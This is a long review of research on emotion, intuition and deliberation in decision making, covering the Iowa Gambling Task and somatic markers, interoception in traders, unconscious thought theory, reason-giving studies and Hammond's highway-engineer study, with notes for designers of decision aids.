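Damasio's hypothesis began with patients like E.V.R., who lost much of his ventromedial prefrontal cortex on both sides because of a brain tumour. He still did well on tests of intelligence, memory and reasoning, and could solve social problems described to him. But in his own life he chose unsuitable friends and business partners and didn't learn from the results. Damasio noticed that such patients also felt and showed little emotion in situations that would make other people emotional, and guessed that this caused their bad decisions.

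*Insensitivity to future consequences following damage to human prefrontal cortex* (Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, 1994) introduced the first laboratory test that could detect the problem, now called the Iowa Gambling Task. The player gets a $2,000 loan in play money and turns over cards, one at a time, from any of four decks. Every card wins something, and some also carry a penalty. The game stops after 100 cards, though the player doesn't know this.

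| Deck | Win on each card | Penalties in ten cards | Result of ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five, adding up to $1,250 | Loses $250 |
| B | $100 | One of $1,250 | Loses $250 |
| C | $50 | Five, adding up to $250 | Gains $250 |
| D | $50 | One of $250 | Gains $250 |

At these rates, someone who drew all 100 cards from A and B would lose the whole loan and $500 more, while someone who kept to C and D would gain $2,500.

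The 44 healthy players tried all the decks, favoured A and B for a while and then moved to C and D. Six patients with ventromedial damage, including E.V.R., kept going back to A and B. Nine patients with damage elsewhere in the brain played like the healthy group, so brain damage in general didn't explain the result. E.V.R. played again a month later, the day after that and six months later, and never improved.

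Bechara and colleagues reversed the game to test whether the patients were greedy for large wins or indifferent to losses. The best decks now had large penalties on every card and, occasionally, still larger rewards. The patients avoided the large penalties and did badly again. This ruled out both explanations, and the researchers concluded that the patients were "oblivious to the future" and chose according to immediate rewards and penalties.

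The Iowa group then looked for the markers themselves. When people become aroused they sweat slightly, which lets a weak electric current pass more easily through the skin of the fingers. *The somatic marker hypothesis*, a critical review by Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence (2006), describes a 1996 study that measured this skin conductance in seven patients with frontal damage and 12 healthy players. Both groups reacted after they won or lost. As the game went on, the healthy players also began to react in the seconds before they chose a card, and reacted more strongly when the card came from a bad deck. The patients didn't develop these anticipatory reactions.

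In *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy* (1997), the group stopped ten healthy players and six patients at intervals to ask what they knew about the game and how they felt about it. On average, the healthy players had a hunch about the decks by about the 50th card and could explain the game by about the 80th. But they reportedly began to sweat before choosing from bad decks, and to prefer good ones, before they had a hunch. Three of the six patients eventually worked out which decks were bad but kept choosing them. If this is right, people can choose well without knowing why, and they can also recognize a bad choice and still make it. The evidence for the second conclusion comes from only three patients.

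### What the players knew

A person who answers "Tell me all you know about what is going on in this game" may leave out anything they aren't sure of. Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, therefore asked more precise questions. They gave 20 students the original open questions and another 20 a detailed questionnaire, after the first 20 cards and then after every ten. The second group rated each deck, named the one they would choose if they had to stay with it, and estimated its average result. They also estimated how much each deck paid, how many cards in ten carried a loss, and how large the average loss was. From these last three answers Maia and McClelland could work out what a player ought to expect:

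expected result per card = win − (losses in ten cards ÷ 10) × average loss

A player who had understood deck B would report a win of $100 on each card and one loss of $1,250 in every ten cards, which is an average net loss of $25 a card.

Maia and McClelland also redefined a good choice as one from either of the two decks with the best average result for that player so far. Early in the game, decks A and B pay better because the order of the cards is fixed and the heavy losses come later, so a player who prefers them at that point is following the evidence.

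From the 20th card onward, most players in the questionnaire group could identify one of the best decks on every measure. Nearly all who chose well could give figures that justified the choice. One woman who chose well gave no such figures but could describe what was wrong with the bad decks. Players named a good deck more reliably than they chose one, perhaps because some liked to explore or gamble. The questions don't seem to have taught them the game, since the two groups' overall choices didn't differ significantly. Maia and McClelland said they hadn't ruled out unconscious influences, and being able to give a reason when asked doesn't prove that the reason produced the choice. Still, these players' choices can be explained without an unconscious signal.

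Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005), in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, replied that this missed the point. Their hypothesis concerned whether a choice involves an emotional signal, conscious or not, whatever the player knew. This is consistent with what Damasio wrote in 1996. They stood by the 1997 finding that healthy players began to prefer the good decks before they knew which ones were good, but denied that the hypothesis depended on it. They also asked why the patients who understood the game didn't sweat before choosing a bad deck, if knowledge makes people sweat. Maia and McClelland had already suggested an explanation, which was that the damage might cut the connections from knowledge to both action and sweating. The patients would then neither act on what they knew nor sweat before a bad choice, even if sweating normally has no effect on choices.

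Maia and McClelland hadn't measured skin conductance, so Fernie and Tunney (2013), in *Learning on the IGT follows emergence of knowledge*, repeated their experiment with electrodes on the players' fingers. Of their 32 players, mostly postgraduate students, half got the open questions and half the detailed ones. Most knew enough to choose well after about 40 cards. Until then, their skin reacted no differently before they chose from good decks than from bad ones. Fernie and Tunney also point out that the 1997 difference between decks, which much of the argument relied on, had never been statistically significant. Their study was small and could have missed a weak early signal, but it doesn't support the idea that the body learns first.

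### What later studies made of the game

Players may sweat before choosing a deck because its results vary widely, not because it is bad. In the original game, the bad decks are also the ones whose results vary most. Maia and McClelland describe an experiment by Tomb and colleagues in which the good decks varied most. Players sweated more before choosing the good decks, but still chose them. The Iowa group answered that the sweating could now reflect a pleasant feeling. If so, sweating alone can't steer players towards or away from a deck, and they must need some other signal to tell good decks from bad.

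The patients may instead have failed because they were slow to abandon a habit that used to pay. Deck B pays $100 on nine cards in a row before the first loss of $1,250. Fellows and Farah tested this explanation by reordering the cards so that the bad decks no longer looked good at the start, and patients with ventromedial damage then did about as well as healthy people. In simpler tasks, patients with damage in this part of the brain could report that the rules had changed but didn't change what they did. Bechara and colleagues replied in 2005 that people need an emotional "stop" signal to break a habit, so their hypothesis also predicts that these patients would fail to break one. This is possible, but it makes the two explanations difficult to tell apart.

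The claim that the problem comes from damage to one brain region has also weakened. Moore, Naragon-Gainey and colleagues (2025), in *The Level and Nature of Impairment on the Iowa Gambling Task*, describe studies in which patients did badly on the task wherever their frontal lobe damage was, and one in which stroke patients with damage to the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, also did badly. One study found a deficit only after ventromedial damage, and another found none in 15 patients with prefrontal damage. The patient groups in these studies ranged from six to 29 people, so some disagreement is to be expected. The Iowa group accept that damage to the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which supports working memory, also impairs performance, but for a different reason.

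Dunn and colleagues note that in two of the Iowa group's own studies, 31% and 37% of healthy players scored as low as the patients with ventromedial damage. Presumably most of these healthy players had ordinary emotions and coped reasonably well with daily life. The game is also hard to repeat with the same person, because players remember which decks to avoid, and *Cognitive chicken or the emotional egg* reports that the effects of this practice can show up years later. A poor score is therefore weak evidence about how any one person makes decisions.

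*Sweating the small stuff* (Simonovic, Stupple and colleagues, 2019) gives the best overall estimate of the link between sweating and performance, based on 20 studies with 1,364 healthy people. Across 15 of these studies, people with stronger anticipatory sweat responses played better, with a correlation of 0.22, which means the responses account for about 5% of the differences in performance. In the eight studies that compared decks, the difference in responses to good and bad decks was smaller still, at 0.10. Simonovic and colleagues suspect that studies with no effect were less likely to be published, in which case the true figures are lower.

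Some critics reject Damasio's hypothesis, the idea behind the game. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, a review of the brain science, treats it as a weakened revival of the nineteenth-century theory of William James and Carl Lange, who held that people feel afraid because they notice their bodies reacting. Damasio proposes that the brain evaluates an event, the body reacts, and the brain then uses that reaction to help decide. The critics consider the last two steps unnecessary because the brain has already evaluated the event before the body reacts. This is a stronger objection to the body's role than to emotion's, and the "as if" loop already allows for choices in which the body does not react.

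### Traders and their heartbeats

If bodily signals help people take risks, people who sense their bodies well should be better at taking them. Kandasamy, Garfinkel and colleagues (2016), in *Interoceptive Ability Predicts Survival on a London Trading Floor*, tested this on 18 men at a London hedge fund who bought and sold futures contracts within minutes or hours. To measure interoception, the sensing of signals from inside one's own body, they had each trader sit still and count his heartbeats without touching his pulse. He did this over six periods of 25 to 50 seconds while a device on his finger recorded the true number. A perfect count scored 100, and a man who counted 40 of 50 heartbeats would score 78.

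The traders' average score was 78.2, against 66.9 for 48 men of similar age who weren't traders, most of them students. Among the traders, the score accounted for 27% of the variation in the previous year's average daily profit and 34% of the variation in years spent trading. Beginners scored about the same as the non-traders, at 68.7, while men with more than eight years of trading experience averaged 85.3 and their scores varied less. Kandasamy and colleagues think this pattern arose because the market drove out traders who were poor at reading their bodies.

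These large effects come from very few people. The sample sizes reported for the comparisons imply that there were five beginners and eight experienced traders. The profit analysis covered 16 men, because one had no trading account of his own and another's profits were so large that they distorted the results. The link held when the researchers ranked the traders by profit and included him. All 18 worked at one firm, and the researchers tested them only once, so they did not observe whether poor scorers were more likely to leave. Experience may improve the score instead. A man can also do well on the counting test by knowing roughly how fast his heart beats and keeping track of the seconds.

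The traders took a second test, in which they judged whether a series of tones was in time with their heartbeats. This test is harder to fake, and neither their scores on it nor their confidence in their counting predicted profit or years in the job. Kandasamy and colleagues say they couldn't establish cause, and that successful traders may just have more time for the gym. *How Neurobiology Elucidates the Role of Emotions in Financial Decision-Making* argues that the result is credible because people who detect their heartbeats accurately tend to have a larger anterior insula, a brain area that tracks financial risk. But that is another correlation, and the review concedes that without such findings the link with trading could have been a fluke. A better test would be to score a few hundred new traders and see who is still trading five years later.

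### Head, heart and gut

Designers of reflection tools, such as Reflecti-Mate, sometimes divide decision making into head, heart and gut. Soosalu, Henwood and Deo (2019), in *Head, heart, and gut in decision making*, offer a scientific version, in which the head stands for analysis, the heart for emotion and the gut for intuition. They treat the networks of nerve cells in the three places as separate "brains" and developed a questionnaire to measure which one a person prefers to use.

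The heart and the gut contain nerve cells, and the gut has a great many. But these cells mostly run the heartbeat and digestion, and nothing in the studies of patients or traders suggests that they evaluate options when people make decisions. Questionnaires can't settle whether they do, because people who agree that they trust their gut aren't reporting on their intestines. If people's answers about emotion separate from their answers about intuition, this shows that they describe the two differently, which they would do in any language that distinguishes "heart" from "gut".

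The physiological studies don't follow the division into head, heart and gut. Kandasamy and colleagues use "gut feeling" for any sensation from inside the body that guides behaviour, and they measured it by asking people about their heartbeats. In *Heart versus head*, Powell, Puustinen-Hopper and de Jode say that the contrast between a rational head and a passionate heart has dominated Western culture since Descartes, and they report that changing the feedback people get from their bodies changes their economic decisions. This is evidence that bodily signals can affect decisions, but not that people have three centres of thought.

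A designer can still use the three words as prompts. "What does your gut say?" is a natural way to ask Ruth for a hunch, and she can understand it without a theory of her nervous system. It becomes a problem when an aid labels her a "gut person" or gives her gut answer a third of the weight in the decision.

### Feelings that come from somewhere else

Psychologists call a feeling "integral" when the decision itself causes it, and "incidental" when it has another cause but is present during the decision. A player's unease about deck B after losing $1,250 on it is integral, while unease from an argument at breakfast is incidental, even if it feels the same.

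*Normatively Irrelevant Affective Cues Affect Risk-Taking under Uncertainty* (2021) added emotional cues unrelated to the game to the card task.

The researchers attached an unpleasant sound to some of the decks, though it had no bearing on the payoffs. When the sound came with the bad decks, players' skin reactions before choosing those decks grew as the game went on, and became stronger than their reactions before the good decks. Their reactions did not grow this way when the sound came with the good decks. This may mean that an unrelated feeling adds to a dislike that experience already supports, and has less effect when experience contradicts it. That would be reassuring, though the players had 100 rounds of experience to weigh against the sound.

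Ruth has far less evidence for ruling out a bad week at home as the cause of her dread, and a skin sensor couldn't identify the cause. She would learn more by being asked again on another day. If the dread comes back after a good weekend, the bad week probably didn't cause it. If it has gone, the bad week may have been the cause, which she couldn't have learned from her table. A decision aid could easily support this by saving her ratings and their dates.

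### When a feeling is a good guide

In *Descartes' Error* (1994), Damasio describes a patient with ventromedial damage who drove to the laboratory on an icy road. Other drivers braked in panic and skidded, but he calmly did what one should do on ice and arrived safely. The next day, Damasio offered him two dates for his next appointment. He spent nearly half an hour listing reasons for and against each, until someone picked one for him and he agreed at once. In their 2005 reply, the Iowa group accept that emotions can also lead to bad decisions, and that patients without normal emotional reactions do better than healthy people at some tasks.

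Cases like this are good evidence that emotion contributes to some choices, particularly personal ones that no calculation can settle. They don't show that a given feeling is right, because people could need emotion to make such choices and still be misled by it in a particular case.

The card game shows how a feeling can mislead. After nine cards from deck B, a player can be $900 up and have good reason to like the deck. The liking is integral, based on experience and produced by a healthy brain. But the deck loses $25 a card on average, which the player can learn only by turning over more cards. Healthy players come to feel the right way about the decks because they turn over dozens of cards. Ruth, who has moved for work once, is roughly in the position of a player who has turned over one card.

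## Laboratory experiments that set intuition against deliberation

To find out whether people choose better by intuition or by deliberation, experimenters usually let some people deliberate, prevent or discourage others from doing so, and compare how many in each group get the right answer. The results are mixed, partly because the tasks differed widely.

### Choosing after a distraction

The Dutch psychologist Ap Dijksterhuis made the boldest claim against deliberation. He proposed in his unconscious thought theory that the mind keeps working on a decision while attention is elsewhere, and that this unconscious thought can combine far more information than conscious thought can. In his account, conscious thought is precise and can follow a rule, such as not exceeding a maximum price, but it takes in only some of a long list of facts and tends to give some of those too much weight. He concluded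 that people should think hard about simple purchases, such as oven mitts, and leave complex ones, such as houses and cars, to unconscious thought.

Dijksterhuis, Bos and colleagues tested this with four imaginary cars in *On Making the Right Choice* (2006). Participants read either four or twelve facts about each car. The facts were 75% good for the best car, 50% for two others and 25% for the worst. Some participants then spent four minutes thinking about the cars, while the others spent the time solving anagrams, knowing they would have to choose a car afterwards. With four facts per car, most of the people who had thought about the cars picked the best one. With twelve, only 25% of them did, the same as random picking, compared with 60% of the people who had solved anagrams. Each group had about 20 people, so the difference is about seven people.

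The same researchers also asked 54 shoppers how much they had thought about something they had just bought, and phoned them a few weeks later to ask how satisfied they were. Those who had thought less were more satisfied at IKEA, where people mostly bought furniture, but less satisfied at a department store that sold clothes and kitchen things. This is weak evidence, because someone may think for a long time when no sofa in the shop is quite right, and later feel lukewarm about the one they bought for the same reason.

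The car experiment had a gap in its design too. Rey, Goldstein and Perruchet (2009) pointed out in *Does unconscious thought improve complex decision making* that it had no group who chose immediately, so nobody can tell whether the anagrams helped or the four minutes of compulsory thinking did harm. Harm is quite plausible, because people who deliberate usually have to work from memory. The psychologists Newell and Shanks explain in The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making* that in the usual version of the task, the facts appear on the screen one at a time, often in random order, and participants can't look at them again. Ruth can reread her table as often as she likes, and any sensible decision aid would let her.

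Other researchers repeated the experiment with mixed results. In 2011 Strick, Dijksterhuis and colleagues combined published and unpublished studies and found that distracted people did better by 0.218 standard deviations, a small but statistically reliable advantage. The advantage was larger under some conditions, such as when the facts about each car appeared together, when pictures accompanied them, and when the distraction was a word-search puzzle rather than anagrams. The theory's supporters suggested that the failed replications might have used the wrong conditions.

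Nieuwenstein, Wierenga and colleagues therefore designed an experiment, reported in *On making the right choice* (2015), that met all the conditions on the supporters' list. They tested 399 first-year psychology students in Amsterdam, far more than in any earlier study they found. Each student chose one of four cars and one of four apartments, making one choice after deliberating and the other after three minutes on a word-search puzzle. The best option had nine good features out of twelve, the two middling ones six and the worst three. Students picked the best option 58.2% of the time after deliberating and 61.9% of the time after the puzzle, a difference that chance could easily produce.

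Nieuwenstein and colleagues also calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the same data. One hypothesis was that distraction makes no difference. They based the other on six experiments by the theory's supporters, in which 62% of distracted people chose the best option, against 31% of those who deliberated. They used only each student's first choice, where 55.6% were right after deliberating and 55.2% after the puzzle. These results were 7.83 times as likely if distraction makes no difference as under the supporters' hypothesis. That is good evidence against an effect as large as the one in the early studies, but weaker evidence against a small one, because the first choices of 399 students are compatible with a true difference of about ten percentage points either way.

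The same researchers then combined 61 effects from published studies, including their own. Of these, 45 were not statistically significant, 12 favoured distraction and four favoured deliberation. The average advantage for distraction was 0.15 standard deviations, close to the figure Strick and colleagues had reported. The two analyses differ mainly in how they treat small studies. In the 2015 collection, the significant results favouring distraction all came from less precise studies with few participants. If journals publish small studies that favour distraction but reject those that favour deliberation, the average will be too high. Nieuwenstein and colleagues used a standard method to estimate the missing studies, which added ten and lowered the average to 0.018, with a margin of error from −0.10 to 0.14. Because the method estimates the results of studies nobody has seen, I would not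 rely on the exact figure.

 The large experiment is harder to explain away, because it met the supporters' own conditions.

Some writers had advised doctors to use unconscious thought for difficult cases, relying on a 2010 study in which clinical psychology students diagnosed two written cases more accurately after four minutes of word puzzles than after four minutes of thought. *A critical review and meta-analysis of the unconscious thought effect* (Vadillo, Kostopoulou and Shanks, 2015) combined this study with three later ones on medical judgement. The average advantage for distraction was 0.14 standard deviations, with a margin of error from −0.16 to 0.43, so it could well be zero. Distraction seemed to help novices slightly and harm experts slightly, whereas Dijksterhuis had suggested that experts should benefit most. Neither effect was reliable on its own.

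Deliberation didn't reliably help the clinicians either. One likely reason is that people mostly make up their minds while they read, before the experimenter asks them to think or gives them a puzzle. When Nieuwenstein's student participants could deliberate for as long as they liked, they took 23 seconds on average, and in one of the medical studies the median was seven seconds.

These experiments provide little evidence about sleeping on a decision. Dijksterhuis and colleagues illustrate their theory with someone who can't choose between Tuscany and the Costa Brava, stops thinking about it, and suddenly wants Tuscany two days later, but the break in the experiments lasted only a few minutes. Jonathan Baron, who edited the journal that published the 2015 replication, told Scientific American that if the effect exists, laboratory experiments can't capture it. If he is right, the laboratory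 results can't support the advice to rely on it. Researchers have published less on the theory since 2011, but Replication Index's *Unconscious Thought Theory in Decline* (2022) shows that citations have kept rising, so readers are likely to keep encountering the original claim.

### Choosing after giving reasons

Other experiments have tested whether explaining a preference can make it less sound. In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) had 49 students taste and rate strawberry jams, then compared their ratings with those of trained experts. Before rating the jams, half the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each one, while the other half wrote about why they had chosen their university subject. The ratings of students who hadn't analysed the jams agreed fairly well with the experts' (a correlation of 0.55), but the ratings of those who had barely agreed with them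 (0.11).

In a second study, 243 students chose between university courses. Some analysed their reasons and others rated every feature of every course. Both groups' choices matched expert opinion less well than those of students who did neither. Wilson and Schooler suggested that people who look for reasons find the ones that are easy to put into words, such as a jam's chunkiness, and then judge by those. In their view, people who rate every feature find something good and something bad about every option, so the options seem more alike.

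However, experts' taste is an odd standard for judging students' choices of jam, because a student who likes sweeter jam than the experts do hasn't made a mistake. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) used a better test, in which people chose a poster to take home and reported a few weeks later how much they liked it. Those who had analysed their reasons were less satisfied. Wilson and colleagues acknowledged that attitudes reached by reflection could be defended as better informed and less impulsive, but they thought that people left to themselves often form satisfactory preferences. They expected reasons to mislead people mainly when they know little about the thing or have mixed feelings about it. Both conditions apply to Ruth, who has never lived in the new city and half wants the job.

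Newell and Shanks, in the MIT Press Reader, question how much the jam study shows. Most students tasted all five jams before giving any reasons, so they may have struggled to remember which was which. In an early version, five students gave their reasons straight after tasting each jam, and they agreed with the experts more closely. This sample is too small to settle anything, but the result suggests that the delay partly explains the other students' weaker agreement with the experts. The students' ratings also closely matched their written reasons, perhaps because they were trying to look consistent.

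Later studies haven't always found that giving reasons does harm. Thorsteinson and Withrow (2009), in *Does unconscious thought outperform conscious thought on complex decisions*, asked some people to give reasons before they rated complex options, and found no significant difference between any of their groups. The two groups that Nieuwenstein and colleagues included in their meta-analysis had only 19 people each, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. People also judged the options from a list of features, rather than by tasting or looking at them.

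That difference in task may explain a good deal. *Deliberation decreases the likelihood of expressing dominant responses* (2020) offers a general account in which deliberating makes people less likely to give the response that comes to them most readily. A poster only has to please its owner, so that response is a good basis for choosing, and deliberating makes the choice worse. In the bat-and-ball problem, the response that comes most readily is "ten cents", which is wrong, so deliberating can only help. The account is sensible, but it helps designers of decision aids only if they can tell in advance which kind of decision the user faces.

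Aids that ask people to explain their feelings may lead them to give too much weight to reasons that are easy to put into words. For example, if an aid asks Ruth why she dreads the move, she may mention the cost of the removal van and then give it more weight than it deserves. Asking her how she feels before asking why would at least preserve her first reaction for comparison.

### Telling people to think fast or slowly

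Deliberation does better on problems with a definite answer. Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2020), in *Comparing fast thinking and slow thinking*, gave 1,706 people online twelve problems in which a tempting answer breaks a rule of statistics. One describes Linda, a former philosophy student who cares deeply about social justice, and asks people to rank several statements about her by probability. Many rank "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" above "Linda is a bank teller". This is wrong because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

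Most earlier experiments compared fast thinkers either with slow thinkers or with people who got no special instructions, but not with both. If the slow group does better than the fast group, it is unclear whether thinking slowly improved the answers or thinking fast made them worse. Lawson and colleagues included all three groups, plus a fourth that could win 50 cents for a correct answer.

| Instructions | People | Typical time per problem | Correct answers |
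|---|---|---|---|
| Give the first answer that comes to mind | 240 | 25 seconds | 52.2% |
| Give your best answer | 746 | 33 seconds | 58.9% |
| Reflect deeply before answering | 237 | 41 seconds | 61.6% |
| Give your best answer, with a possible bonus | 248 | 35 seconds | 60.6% |

People who hurried did 6.7 percentage points worse than the group given no special instructions. Those who reflected did only 2.7 points better, and this gain was not reliable after accounting for what people already knew. Most of the gap between fast and slow thinkers therefore came from hurrying. People left alone seem to have thought for about as long as was useful, so an aid that tells unhurried users to think harder probably won't help much.

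Knowing the rules made a much bigger difference. At least a day earlier, Lawson and colleagues had tested whether participants could apply each rule when there was no tempting wrong answer. For the rule behind the Linda problem, one question was whether it is more likely that Sally's car is green or that it is green and has Bluetooth speakers. Among people who got no special instructions, those who answered both easy questions about a rule correctly solved 68.5% of the harder problems that depended on it, compared with 26.5% for those who missed both. Some of this gap reflects general ability, since people who knew one rule also did better on problems that needed a different one, but knowing the matching rule predicted success best.

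The experiment doesn't establish that an aid should teach the rule and then slow the user down. Lawson and colleagues measured people's knowledge but didn't teach them anything, and telling people to reflect helped those who knew the rule no more than those who didn't. There was weak evidence that haste did more harm to those who knew the rule, possibly because they needed time to apply it.

In a smaller study, *Time Is Money* (2021), researchers asked 58 people to decide intuitively and 42 to decide deliberately. On average, both groups gave the rational answer to 54% of a set of classic problems. But with groups this small, the true difference could be as large as ten percentage points in either direction, so the result is compatible with the 9.4-point gap between Lawson's fast and slow groups.

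People tend to think well of deliberation whether or not it has helped. In the experiments reported in *Humans and LLMs rate deliberation as superior to intuition* (2025), people judging descriptions of quick and careful reasoners preferred the careful ones, even when the descriptions gave both the same score on a reasoning test. Users might therefore praise an aid for making them deliberate even if it doesn't improve their decisions.

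### Asking for two answers

To find out whether people who end up with the right answer started with it, which comparing groups can't show, experimenters ask each person twice. Participants first give the answer that comes to mind, then take as long as they like and answer again. Stricter versions limit deliberation on the first answer by setting a deadline of a few seconds and making participants remember something, such as a pattern of dots, while they give it. De Neys's point that many people who end up right were right from the start is based on these experiments.

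Lawson and colleagues gave their twelve problems in this form to another 235 people, with no deadline and nothing to remember. The first answers were right 50.7% of the time and the second answers 59.1%. If few people changed a right answer to a wrong one, about six in seven of the right second answers were already right the first time. Some of those must have been lucky guesses, and without a deadline some people may have deliberated before their first answer.

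Their pilot study with the bat-and-ball problem came out differently. Only eight of 88 people said "five cents" at first, and 28 did after reflecting, so at least 20 of the 28 had started with a wrong answer. How often people reach the right answer by intuition rather than by later correction evidently depends on the problem. A prompt to reconsider can help when most people have to work the answer out, as they do here.

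Answering first did no obvious harm, since the second answers were about as accurate as those of people who answered only once with no special instructions. This is mildly reassuring for aids that make users commit to an answer before showing them the AI's. People who reflected before giving their only answer did slightly better, but that difference was no longer reliable once Lawson and colleagues controlled for knowledge of the rules.

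### Beginners, single choices and an answer fixed in advance

Nearly all the participants in these experiments were students or people completing online surveys, and the cars they judged were fictional. The main exceptions were the doctors in the medical studies, who still judged written cases rather than patients. When intuition does worse than deliberation in one of these experiments, the intuition tested is usually a beginner's first impression, so the result is weak evidence about the intuition of someone who has made the same kind of judgement for twenty years.

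Participants also made only one or a few choices and, unlike players of the Iowa card game, didn't learn how well they had chosen. A single choice is a poor measure of how well someone usually chooses, since it depends on whether they were concentrating and whether they care about cars. As Nieuwenstein and colleagues point out, small groups may differ in these ways by chance, and the experimenter can mistake the resulting difference in their choices for an effect of deliberation.

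Finally, the experimenter decides which answer is right. In the Linda problem, a rule of probability determines the answer. Lawson and colleagues deliberately chose problems of that kind, and they warn against extending their results to choices that depend on personal preference. In the car task, the best car is usually the one with the most good features, so a cup holder can count as much as fuel economy. If Ruth listed nine good points for the new job and six for the old one, this scoring would make the new job the correct answer, even if the nine included free parking and the six included all her friends. Newell and Shanks report that when researchers asked participants how much each feature mattered to them, most had chosen the car that their own ratings favoured, whether they had deliberated, solved puzzles or answered at once. Many of the "wrong" choices may therefore have been right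 for the people who made them.

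## Experts' judgements checked against real outcomes

In most laboratory experiments, the experimenter fixes the right answer in advance. Kenneth Hammond thought this had biased research against intuition. Usually people answer by intuition, and the researcher measures how far their answers fall short of the one given by a formula from probability theory or statistics. Hammond, Hamm and colleagues (1984) pointed out in *The Relative Efficacy of Intuitive and Analytical Cognition* that an intuitive judge can at best match the formula, because the formula supplies the right answer.

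They also complained that researchers disagree about which formula is rational, so the verdict on intuition depends on which one is used. The formula in a journal article has all the information it needs and contains no arithmetic mistakes, whereas a person calculating an answer may lack a fact, pick the wrong equation or misplace a decimal point. A fairer test would have the same person judge by intuition and by analysis, and check both against the facts. Hammond (1986), in *A Theoretically Based Review of Theory and Research in Judgment*, put this in terms of the two standards for a good judgement, correspondence and coherence. Someone who says "I may not be able to explain it, but I know I'm right" is claiming correspondence, so showing that the judgement lacks coherence is beside the point.

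### Highway engineers and forty roads

Hammond's team tried this test on 21 highway engineers, each of whom spent about 20 hours on it. The engineers judged 40 stretches of two-lane country road in Colorado for beauty, safety and capacity (the number of vehicles a road can carry in an hour). The team chose these tasks because they fall at different points on Hammond's continuum from intuition to analysis. Engineers have a manual for calculating capacity but no rule for judging beauty. Safety lies in between, because they broadly agree on which features affect it but have no accepted equation.

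The engineers first judged the roads from film strips, spending about a minute on each. At least a week later, they judged the same roads from bar graphs of eight to ten features, such as lane width or the steepness of the hills, spending about 19 seconds on each. At least a week after that, they received only the names of the features, along with paper and a calculator, and wrote their own formula for each task.

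To see whether the task and the display affected how the engineers thought, the team scored each engineer's thinking in all nine combinations. An engineer counted as more analytical if his judgements were consistent, if he did more than add up the features, if he was usually very close but occasionally far out, and if he trusted his method more than his answers. The team also scored each combination on properties from Hammond's list, such as how many cues it had and how much they overlapped. The two scores rose together for 19 of the 21 engineers. The average correlation was 0.506, so the task and display only partly determined how the engineers thought.

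When the team separated the influence of the display from that of the task, a one-point change in the display went with more than twice as large a shift in thinking as a one-point change in the task (regression weights of 0.599 and 0.244). But the three displays differed from each other less than the three tasks did, so the display and the task mattered about equally over the range tested. Part of the display's influence also comes from the method, since a formula treats every road alike and an engineer judging by eye doesn't. The result still matters to designers because they can change the display, even though they can rarely change the user's problem.

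The team then measured accuracy by correlating each engineer's judgements of the roads with a standard. A correlation of 1 would mean his judgements rose and fell exactly with the standard, and a correlation of 0 would mean they had no connection with it.

| | Beauty | Safety | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard for a right answer | Ratings by 91 citizens | Accident rate over seven years | Result from the *Highway Capacity Manual* |
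| Engineers most accurate with their own formula | 18 of 21 | 10 of 21 | 9 of 20 |
| Engineers more accurate with the film or the bar graph | 3 of 21 | 11 of 21 | 11 of 20 |
| Formulas that contained a slip | 8 | 7 | 9 |
| Typical correlation between a faulty formula and its corrected version | 0.997 | 0.715 | 0.668 |

On capacity, 11 of 20 engineers did better without a formula, even though this was the most analytical task and the standard was itself a formula. This shows that people's own analysis doesn't set an upper limit on their accuracy. It is weaker evidence for intuition, because the film and the bar graph gave each engineer two chances to beat his formula. If the three displays had been equally good, the formula would have been best for about seven engineers in each task, but it was best for nine, ten and 18. The engineers also always used the formula last, after judging every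 road twice.

Only the safety task checked the engineers' judgements against a real outcome in the ordinary sense. In the capacity task they were in effect trying to match an official manual, and in the beauty task they were predicting the opinions of people who had seen the same film strips or pictures from them.

Some of the formulas failed because of slips in writing them. One engineer meant his capacity formula to subtract several factors from a maximum, but he put in one minus sign too many. The formula then tended to give high values to the roads with the lowest capacity, with a correlation of −0.574, the worst in the group. When the researchers corrected this and a smaller mistake, the correlation became 0.879, the best in the group. Another engineer, working on safety, meant to give the less important features a weight of 0.08 but wrote 0.8, so they counted for most. His answers were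 wrong by 44 on average, on a scale that he meant to run from 0 to 32. A slip in a formula can affect the answers for every road, whereas misjudging a road on film affects only that road.

The team also estimated how well each engineer would have done without slips in his formula or random inconsistency in his judgements from film and bar graphs. On that estimate, 12 of 20 would have judged capacity better without a formula, as would 12 of 21 for safety and 14 of 21 for beauty. The engineers seem to have known at least as much when judging by eye as when using a formula. But an engineer can't just decide to be consistent when judging from film, so the estimate reflects his knowledge rather than the accuracy he could achieve in practice.

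### A prediction that failed

Hammond had predicted that people would do best when the display suited the task, so the engineers should have judged beauty best from film and worst from a formula. To the researchers' surprise, the opposite happened, and 18 of the 21 engineers were most accurate with their formulas.

Their explanation is convincing. None of the engineers had written a formula for beauty before, so most of them added up the features they were given, such as colour and vegetation. The citizens' ratings followed almost exactly the same pattern, as if each citizen had added up the features without knowing it. The features also overlapped heavily, so giving them the wrong weights hardly mattered. The engineers seem to have used the same rule less consistently when judging from film. The formulas also had the advantage of using feature ratings averaged over 14 of the citizens, so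 people had already judged the features by eye and the formulas only had to combine their ratings.

The evidence that matching thinking to the task improves accuracy is weak. Engineers were somewhat less accurate when their thinking was further from the kind the task called for, with an average correlation of −0.37. Within individual tasks, the pattern held for capacity, disappeared for safety and reversed for beauty. The team also scored how well each display suited each task, and reported a correlation of −0.18 between this score and accuracy. Under their scoring, this means that suitable displays did slightly worse, although they described it as a slight advantage.

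Later accounts make the finding sound firmer. The 1984 abstract describes accuracy as "related in part" to the match between thinking and task, but the abstract of *Direct comparison of the efficacy of intuitive and analytical cognition* (Hammond, Hamm and colleagues, 1987) omits "in part". Later still, *intuitions about intuition* reports that performance is best when thinking and task match. A designer who uses this study to justify fitting the display to the task is relying on a small effect that ran in the opposite direction for one task in three.

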